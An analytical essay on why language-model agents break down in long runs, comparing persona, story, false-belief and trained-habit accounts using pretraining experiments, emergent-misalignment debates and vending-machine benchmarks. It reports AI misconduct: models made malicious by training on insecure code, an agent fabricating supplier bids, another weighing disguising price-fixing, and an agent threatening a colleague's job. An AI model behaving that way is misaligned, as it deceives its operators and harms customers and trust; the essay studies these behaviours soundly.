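The best candidate for a successful prediction comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model behaves worse because it was trained on so much text about AIs behaving badly. Alex Turner had already published the idea in March 2025, and Tice and colleagues credit his essay, along with those of Janus and nostalgebraist, with heavily influencing their interest and experimental design.

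They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only what the models read about AI. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The documents included mock research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and some science fiction. Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had written documents about the situations in some of the questions but not the others. The models chose the misaligned action at the following rates:

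| Pretraining data | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. Turner's idea implied this result, and it could have turned out otherwise. The advantage also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

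The evidence about bad examples is much weaker. Each question had two options, so random choices would score 50%, and a model at 51% had not clearly learned to prefer the bad action. In situations that the documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference. After post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later, which is plausible but explains the result after the fact. They also trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

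Two further results bear on the story account in particular. Adding long works of fiction with admirable AIs in them, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped far less than adding the synthetic documents. Perhaps the models were too small to apply lessons from fiction to high-stakes decisions, or too much of each story was about other things. Either way, plain descriptions of what an AI does seem to have shaped these models more than plots did. Training on text about good AIs also failed to protect a model from emergent misalignment, though a firmly established good character might have been expected to be harder to corrupt.

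The experiment therefore supports an advance prediction about the direction of the effect of good examples. Whether it supports the persona theory over simpler explanations is less clear. A model that had only learned what usually follows the words "AI assistant" would also choose the aligned action more often after reading thousands of documents in which AIs did so.

### The dispute under the persona selection post

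Marks and colleagues cite emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made models malicious, as evidence for the persona theory. A commenter on their forum post objected that they could have explained most of their evidence equally well if it had come out the other way. If the models had not become malicious, Marks and colleagues could have said that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but badly taught, since secure code is hard to write. The theory would then have seemed to predict that the model would remain a decent character who was bad at security. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

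Marks replied that the training examples did not look like honest mistakes. The assistant inserted a hole for no apparent reason, which is surely more typical of a sarcastic or malicious person than a well-meaning one. Marks would not have taken the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the theory, but thought it would be "insane" to count that absence as evidence for the theory.

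The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that programmers make such mistakes every day, for instance by giving everyone permission to change a file because that makes an error message go away. Careless programmers so outnumber competent malicious ones that someone who writes insecure code is still very unlikely to be malicious. On this view, a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would support the theory, and a malicious one would count against it. Marks answered with an example from the data, in which a medical app processed users' insurance details with a tool whose documentation warns against that use. More importantly, he argued that the trained model should be compared with the original, because the theory predicts that malice becomes more common after the training, however rare it was to begin with.

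Marks is right on this point. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious programmers are 50 times as likely as others to leave a particular kind of hole. A programmer who leaves one then has about a 5% chance of being malicious. Carelessness is still a much more likely explanation, as the commenter said, but the chance of malice has risen nearly fiftyfold. Marks slightly weakened his point by assuming, unnecessarily, that they both thought malice was more likely, which the commenter had just denied.

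But this settles only the direction of the change. If malicious programmers were merely twice as likely to leave the hole, the chance of malice would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a test with a few hundred questions would probably miss it. The persona theory does not predict whether they are 2 or 50 times as likely, so its supporters could easily have excused a null result, though they could not have counted it as support.

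Marks can consistently treat emergent misalignment as strong evidence for the theory and its absence as only weak evidence against it. Suppose the effect had a 30% chance under the theory and a 5% chance under its rivals. Finding it would favour the theory by 6 to 1, while not finding it would favour the rivals by only 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. But nobody recorded the probability under the theory beforehand. The commenter who demanded a recorded prediction was asking for that number, and Marks had no answer.

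His better example was the bird names. Old bird names are clearly more common in 19th-century writing than in modern writing, so a model that stayed modern after training on them would be hard to claim as support for the theory. The commenter tried, suggesting that obscure internet communities might enjoy using outdated names, but admitted this was a stretch. The example still has the same weakness as the insecure code, because some models stay modern after the same training, and no one seems to count them as evidence against the theory.

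Marks denied having looked for evidence to fit a theory he already held. Emergent misalignment had helped convince him, and he said it had moved other sceptics too. This is a good defence against the charge of cherry-picking, but not against the charge of hindsight. The commenter replied that if the effect had not existed, its absence would have convinced Marks instead. Marks's reasoning about direction makes that unlikely, though only a prediction recorded beforehand could have ruled it out.

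Some evidence from models' internal activity also favours Marks. In their replies to *Nature*'s referees, Betley and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers who looked for patterns of activity that control emergent misalignment. The researchers labelled the strongest pattern a "toxic persona", and others involved sarcasm and deliberately bad advice. A theory about faulty code or lost refusals would not predict these patterns. This is also a retrodiction, but it depends less on reading a character into a model's answers.

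### The case that these papers confirm the simulator account

The essayist who thought emergent misalignment had been obvious went much further than Marks and argued that eight papers, four of them from Evans's teams, confirm the simulator account. Members of those teams told the essayist they had read *Simulators* but had not used it to choose their experiments. The essayist compared them to naturalists who had read Darwin, paid him little attention, and collected evidence for evolution anyway.

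This is a fair point about the experiments, because researchers who were not trying to confirm the theory had no reason to prefer results that supported it. But someone could still choose an interpretation that favours the theory afterwards. And if people who knew the theory were surprised by every one of these results, the theory does not seem to make them easy to foresee.

The essayist's own reasoning about the insecure code shows why. The essay lists people who might keep adding security holes without being asked, including a spy, a professor's assistant preparing class examples and an internet troll. The spy would behave well elsewhere to avoid suspicion, the assistant would have no reason to misbehave, and the troll would be unpleasant about everything. The essayist gave the troll no more than about a 20% chance. When the essayist described the behaviour to Claude without naming the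 experiment, Claude produced a similar list of motives, only some of which would spread to other topics. A list like this could have fit a model that became broadly malicious or one that did not.

The essayist also argued that carelessness stops being a good explanation after several examples, because a careless programmer would make other kinds of mistake too. This answers the commenter's objection, but it predicts a stronger effect than the one observed. Suppose that a careless programmer leaves a hole in half of such programs and a malicious one in all of them. Starting from a 0.1% chance of malice, ten programs with holes raise it to 51%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%. After 6,000 examples an ideal reasoner would have no doubt, yet the trained models still gave many normal answers. Innocent motives or the brevity of the training can explain this, but those explanations are added after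 seeing the result.

A later experiment is an even clearer case. Researchers trained a model on dangerous advice and marked every example as coming from a user in Singapore. The model then wrote in its reasoning that people from Singapore might like dangerous answers. The essayist counted this as a success for the simulator account, but noted that the model might instead have inferred that the assistant had a grudge against Singaporeans, which presumably would also have counted as a success.

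The essay concluded that emergent misalignment is moderate evidence that the simulator account is true and strong evidence that it is useful. The first claim seems about right, since the account fits the results from the controls, the base models and several other kinds of training data. The second is harder to accept, because the essay's main reason for it was that the result had surprised the leading AI companies. Their surprise shows only that a good prediction would have been valuable. To show that the account is useful for forecasting, someone needs to use it to make such a prediction.

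Supporters of the persona theory had at least one opportunity to predict a result in advance. AI companies train some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure the models' most dangerous abilities. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's models of this kind turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which the company had not intended or noticed. Someone who took the persona theory seriously might have expected that a character willing to help with anything would not be entirely nice. But the model that Betley and colleagues trained to accept harmful requests had shown almost no misalignment of this sort, so the theory's supporters could have cited a precedent for either result.

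### From a trained character to a single run

Even if the persona theory had predicted all of this, it would lend only limited support to the story account. In these experiments, researchers train a model and then measure its traits, usually with one question at a time. The story account is about how a model's behaviour changes during one long run, with no further training.

Evidence for the persona theory would support narrative-escalation explanations only if we also assume that a model infers from the events in its own transcript how the story will end, and then writes towards that ending, much as it infers the Assistant's character from examples during training. This assumes both that a transcript can affect a model in the way training does, and that the model infers a plot from it and not only a personality.

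Some evidence weighs against the first assumption. One of *Nature*'s referees noted that emergent misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues put the insecure code in the model's input instead of training on it. More examples or a different model might change that result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that a model's character can also shift during a conversation, without training, but that this happened mostly in weaker models and AI companies have worked hard to prevent it. Training on a few hundred examples can still transform a model's character. So the two processes may be related, but a theory that correctly predicts one can't be relied on to predict the other.

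The experiments provide no evidence for the second assumption, because none of them involves a sequence of events. A model trained on insecure code gives malicious answers to the first question it receives. If such a model ran a vending machine, the persona theory would lead us to expect it to cheat customers from the first day, whereas the story account predicts that it would start out honest and break down by the hundredth.

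Without the premise, these experiments lend the story account little support. Suppose again that someone gives the story account a one in four chance of being true if the wider theory is true. If the experiments raise their confidence in the wider theory from 60% to 80%, their confidence in the story account rises only from 15% to 20%. To raise it much further, they would need evidence that bears on the one in four estimate, which can only come from observing agents over long runs.

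## How much each account explains

The table compares four accounts of agent breakdowns against eight facts about how agents have behaved over long runs. An account "predicts" a fact if it makes that fact more likely than its opposite without further assumptions. It "permits" a fact if it would have fitted the opposite about as well, and it is "silent" if it has no bearing on it. All eight facts were already public, so even "predicts" means retrodiction here.

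The story column is for the claim that a setback starts the drama, which then keeps the agent from recovering. The last column covers anything that training made more likely, including over-eagerness and a tendency to become distressed.

| Fact | Story | False belief | Self-conditioning | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns usually start with confusion over a delivery | permits | predicts | permits | permits |
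| They start at very different times | silent | permits | permits | silent |
| They last long after the original mistake | predicts | permits | predicts | permits |
| Some agents write in an increasingly dramatic tone | predicts | silent | permits | permits |
| Models fail differently after the same mistake | permits | silent | permits | predicts |
| Some agents fail without drama | silent | permits | permits | permits |
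| Some agents recover | permits | predicts | permits | silent |
| Newer models rarely break down in this way | permits | permits | permits | permits |

The totals mean little, because the rows overlap and some matter more than others. Several of the marks are also open to dispute.

### Disputed marks

The story account is strongest on tone. Self-conditioning can explain why an agent keeps shouting once it has started, but not why it starts. Training can explain a tendency to shout, as it seems to in Gemma, but a general appeal to training would equally well explain a model that had learned to stay calm. Still, the story account predicts only that the tone will escalate, not that one agent will make legal threats while another narrates gloomily.

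The false-belief account is rated only "permits" for persistence. A false belief can last until something corrects it, but the account does not by itself explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet never checked its storeroom again.

The trained-habit account predicts differences between models because companies train their models differently. Andon Labs' radio stations fit this prediction. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each started with the same prompt, $20 and full control of a station, and developed four entirely different personalities. But each model ran only one station, so the experiment can't show how much two stations run by the same model would have differed.

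In a 2026 talk, Petersson described a smaller experiment that addressed that problem. Andon Labs copied the history of a real station and replayed a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches, testing each of four models 25 times. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. We would expect such large gaps between models if the trained-habit account were right. Gemini's even split is harder to explain with that account, because the same model did opposite things with the same history. Sonnet's original vending runs, which ranged from a thriving business to a report to the FBI, are hard to explain for the same reason.

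Copying an earlier message doesn't depend on its tone, so self-conditioning could explain failures without drama. But the clearest case of such a failure is o3-mini, which is a reasoning model. Reasoning models seemed immune to self-conditioning in the best experiment on it, so "predicts" seems too strong a rating here.

The mark for recovery is based mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went back to work after discovering that its products had arrived. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent fits less well, because it recovered after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as a prank, replacing one false belief with another. Perhaps an agent needs only a belief that lets it resume its job, whether or not the belief is true. Someone could test this by falsely telling a vending agent that its missing goods are delayed and will arrive tomorrow.

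### Vending-Bench 2

In Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the original benchmark, an agent runs its machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says the new version adds suppliers who may try to cheat the agent, deliveries that can be late or fail, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with $11,182, from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

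The new version gives agents more chances to be wrong about a delivery, yet its makers say models now survive the whole year. The published scores alone can't confirm this, because an average of $11,182 could include one run that ended with nothing if the other four averaged $13,977. An agent can also survive the year without doing useful work the whole time.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes such quieter failures. Claude Opus 4.8 often left its vending machine mostly empty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". In a competitive version of the benchmark, it priced a Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Repeatedly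 revising plans while the machine is empty is close to a breakdown, but none of these failures resembles writing to the FBI.

The company's other concern in 2026 was misconduct. Andon Labs reported in June that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids during its record-setting run. A defender of the narrative-escalation account could extend it to this misconduct by saying that the models were now following a crime story instead of a tragedy.

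Drama also persists in Andon Labs' real shops. Backlund told Latent Space about an agent that ordered a colleague not to buy something and insisted it had full control of the situation. The colleague had already started the checkout and bought the item anyway. The first agent replied that this was the third time the colleague had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about its job. Both agents were running on a recent Sonnet model. Backlund told the story as a funny exception to a division of labour that now works quite well.

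### Whether anyone predicted the improvement

The story account gave no reason to expect breakdowns to become rarer, since the pretraining text presumably still contains many stories about failing businesses. Its defenders can say that post-training now keeps the Assistant from following such plots. But if breakdowns had become longer and more elaborate, they could have explained that too, by saying that more capable models are better at writing tragedies.

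Under the false-belief account, newer models should break down less often if they misread fewer delivery emails. It is plausible that they do, but nobody has published misreading rates for old or new models.

The research on self-conditioning came closest to a prediction. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning protected models from their own earlier errors, so someone could have forecast that reasoning agents would stay in business longer. Sinha and colleagues did not make that forecast, and the results of o3-mini, a reasoning model, would have been hard to reconcile with it.

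Backlund offered Latent Space an explanation based on training, saying that very full context windows had more or less crashed the early models when labs weren't yet training for long inputs. He may be right about the training, but his own paper found no clear link between failures and a full memory.

Petersson said Opus 4.8 scored so poorly that his team first suspected a fault in the benchmark. They then looked at Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, where, by his account, the company reported removing a part of post-training meant to develop business skills. Someone who attributes agents' behavior to trained habits could have read this before the test and predicted the drop.

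Andon Labs' report had proposed a different cause. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at its "Max" setting as at "High", so the program had to compress the agent's history more than twice as often, and the agent may have forgotten more. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Both causes could be real, and both explanations came after the result. Fable 5 also scored below Opus 4.7, but changing its reasoning setting made little difference, so frequent compression is probably not a general explanation for weak scores.

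Someone with no account of why agents break down, who assumed only that newer models do most things better, would have expected breakdowns to become rarer. They would have been wrong about the scores of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

### Whether the accounts answer different questions

One objection to the table is that it treats compatible explanations as rivals. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry them out. His example was a cash register. It adds prices because addition suits the rules of shopping, it may add them digit by digit from the right, and it may use metal wheels or a chip. All three explanations can be true at once. Perhaps "the model is continuing a tragedy" likewise describes what the model is doing, and "the model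 is copying its earlier messages" describes how it does it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar kind of high-level description. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent and predicts what it will do from its beliefs and goals. People play against chess computers this way without knowing anything about the program. The stance explains Sonnet's report to the FBI fairly well. If the business had closed and someone was still taking $2 a day from its account, reporting a theft would make sense.

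The false-belief account is therefore as much a high-level description as the story account, even though it identifies a removable cause. The two differ more in what they assume about the agent. Dennett noted that when a thing malfunctions, people usually fall back on how it is built, because they can no longer expect it to act rationally. A sensible shopkeeper would not cite the laws of physics to declare that the shop cannot exist. When an agent can no longer be expected to act rationally, the story account offers another way to predict it, by asking what usually happens next in this kind of story.

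In a forum discussion of *Simulators*, one critic of the simulator account conceded that it gives reasonable predictions if its supporters don't mean it as a claim about mechanisms, but thought this was only because it nearly restates the training task. A supporter agreed that mechanistic claims would be overconfident. He also said that his own claims covered only base models, and that the approach didn't work for models trained further on human feedback. The vending agents had all been through post-training, so this agreement doesn't cover them.

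Descriptions of the same system at different levels also have to agree about what happens. A cash register's total can't be $12 at one level and $15 at another. The story and false-belief accounts predict different recovery rates for agents with a dramatic history once they learn where their goods are, so the two accounts can't both be right.

Agreement alone does not make a high-level description useful. A traffic jam consists only of cars, but a driver who hears about one can predict a late arrival without knowing anything about the individual cars. "Tragedy" would need to be useful in the same way. Dennett would have accepted this requirement, since he justified the intentional stance by its success in prediction.

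*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) applies a related distinction to simulations that use language models. The distinction comes from the philosopher Frances Egan, who separates the computation a system performs from the "intentional gloss" people put on it. For a language model, the computation produces probabilities for the next token, and the gloss might be the persona that a researcher takes the model to represent. The computation doesn't guarantee that a gloss is correct, so glosses such as "tragedy" and "false belief" need their own justification.

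### Forecasting the next 50 steps

A forecasting test could provide that justification. Researchers would stop many runs at fixed points, while the agents were still working, and forecast whether each agent would break down in the next 50 steps. They could count a breakdown if the agent left its machine empty throughout those steps despite having goods in the storeroom. The forecast would come from a formula such as:

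log-odds of a breakdown = b₀ + b₁ × errors + b₂ × context length + b₃ × false belief + b₄ × genre

The simulation's records would show how many errors the agent had made and whether it was wrong about its stock. Raters who had seen only the transcript up to that point would code the genre as 1 for a collapse drama and 0 for anything else. Researchers would estimate the weights, b₀ to b₄, from one set of runs, with and without the genre term, then compare the two versions on other runs.

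The Brier score is a common measure of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a breakdown and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Suppose that 30 of 100 agents break down. Forecasting 30% for every agent gives a score of 0.210. Now suppose that raters label 40 of the agents dramatic, and that 20 of these and 10 of the other 60 break down. Forecasting 50% for the dramatic agents and 17% for the rest lowers the score to 0.183.

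But if the 40 dramatic agents are also the 40 that are wrong about their stock, a forecaster who knows only which agents have false beliefs also scores 0.183, so the genre label doesn't improve the forecasts. To pass the test, it would have to improve them by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand, such as 0.01.

The label should also predict breakdowns better than a plain measure of tone, such as a frustration score or a count of capital letters. If counting capitals works just as well, classifying the agent's story as a tragedy is unnecessary. The other terms should be tested the same way, and context length might well turn out to be useless.

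Researchers should keep all the messages from one run on the same side of the split, and test some models they did not use to estimate the weights. Otherwise the formula might only identify particular agents. Andon Labs' method of copying a history could supply the data, since 25 continuations from one moment give a rate rather than a single outcome. The rate would still be rough, because even zero breakdowns in 25 continuations would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%. Opus 4.8's empty machines suggest that some newer models would fail often enough for such a test, at least by this measure.

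A genre label that passed the test could predict breakdowns without causing them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, which helps to predict the weather but doesn't produce it. Researchers would still have to rewrite the agents' histories to find out whether changing the story changes the outcome. Failure would be harder to explain away, except in one case. If false beliefs always caused drama and drama always caused breakdowns, the label would add nothing to the forecast even though the drama mattered. That is unlikely, because in the original runs Sonnet and o3-mini made similar mistakes about deliveries but wrote in completely different tones.

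### A mistake and a persona

On a mixed account, a mistake starts the breakdown and the model's persona shapes its form, so Claude 3.5 Haiku sues, Gemini despairs and o3-mini politely announces the next day. This fits the table better than any single column does, but it is also harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any surprise about timing on the mistake and any surprise about behaviour on the persona. To make it testable, they would need to commit to separate predictions about timing and behaviour.

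The claim about mistakes would fail if breakdowns often began when nothing had gone wrong. Andon Labs' founders described a possible example to Latent Space. They sometimes woke to find that two of their shop agents had been talking to each other all night. The messages had become existential and religious, with more and more capital letters, and then endless emojis. Petersson guesses that the agents' own messages crowded out news from the outside world, and the agents drifted back towards what training had made them. The founders did not say whether a mistake came first. If none did, the mixed account can't explain this loss of useful behaviour.

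The claim about personas implies that one model's failures should resemble each other more than they resemble other models' failures. Researchers could give five models the same set of mistakes, remove the names and distinctive phrases from 100 failed runs, and have raters guess which model produced each one. Raters guessing at random would get about 20 right, and 28 or more only about 3% of the time. If the raters did no better than chance, the persona would not be shaping the breakdowns in any way people could recognize.

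This way of dividing the explanation could also be wrong. If the same model recovered from the same mistake more often when given a calmer persona, the persona would partly explain why the agent broke down, as well as the form the breakdown took.
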